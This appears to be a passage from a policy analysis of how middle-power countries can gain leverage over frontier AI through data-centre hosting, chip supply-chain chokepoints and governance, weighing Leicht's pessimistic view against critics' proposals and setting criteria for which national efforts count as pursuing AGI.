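A country with land and power can attract companies by letting them open data centres sooner. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In their model, a one-year delay costs the owner of an American site about $550 million over its life, while doubling the electricity price costs $441 million. Large projects take about 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Germany would therefore gain more from faster permits and grid connections than from subsidised power. The host can tax the site or reserve some of its capacity, but hosting gives it no control over the models, as the Gulf deals show.

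Other countries hold parts of the chip supply chain, such as ASML's lithography machines in the Netherlands and high-bandwidth memory in South Korea. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends concentrating on one or two such strengths and using them to bargain for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. Governments may be giving some of that leverage away. According to A News, the declaration on AI supply chains that the United States and nine partners signed in November 2026 sets up working groups on security, supply chains and the use of AI. The A News report does not mention guaranteed access to American models.

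#### Do middle powers overrate their influence?

In this debate, "middle powers" are mostly advanced countries other than the United States and China that have no frontier developer. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues that these countries should worry about AI more than the people building it do, because they will feel its disruption without owning the companies that profit from it. He also doubts that they can govern it from outside, since the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act and Washington rejects foreign limits on American developers. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) advise middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their own economies and governments.

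*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules themselves. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires a developer to have its model evaluated. On this evidence, Leicht is mostly right about regulation.

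Leicht's critics would rely more on the supply chain. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* proposes that these countries insist on the same commercial access as American companies and, if Washington refuses, stop sending AI chips to the United States and be willing to turn to China. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj wants them to pool their chokepoints and bargain for access before they consider anything as expensive as Leicht's laboratory.

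The record so far supports Leicht's view. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China since 2019, largely because Washington pressed it to, and got no guaranteed access to American models in return. The threat to cut off chips is also hard to believe, since South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence. A smaller demand might work better. Leicht would withhold machines and memory only if the United States stopped selling chips to the joint laboratory. That threat would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue.

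Middle powers may also have influence that doesn't depend on threats. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that they could evaluate models independently or check whether the great powers are keeping to an agreement. Norway and Finland led a joint statement by 20 countries and the EU calling for controls on frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), though the statement is not binding.

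### Which choices count as pursuing AGI

A follower that tries to match the best models counts as pursuing AGI, or as trailing if it lags by more than a year. This holds even if it uses distillation, as long as the developer did its own pre-training. Fine-tuning a downloaded model doesn't count, and neither does Fugu, which gets most of its ability from other companies' models.

A joint laboratory would count for all its members if it trained models near the frontier, and the "Who controls the work" column would then have to list the consortium. EFAI doesn't meet that standard yet, because its first research topics don't include a general-purpose model and its budget is too small to train one near the frontier.

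A country that trades chips, tools or sites for a model is buying access to it. A country that follows Leicht and Ball's advice to concentrate on using AI well is also buying access, though that may still be the best choice for most countries. South Korea, for example, would remain a customer even if it exchanged memory chips for a permanent right to use Claude.
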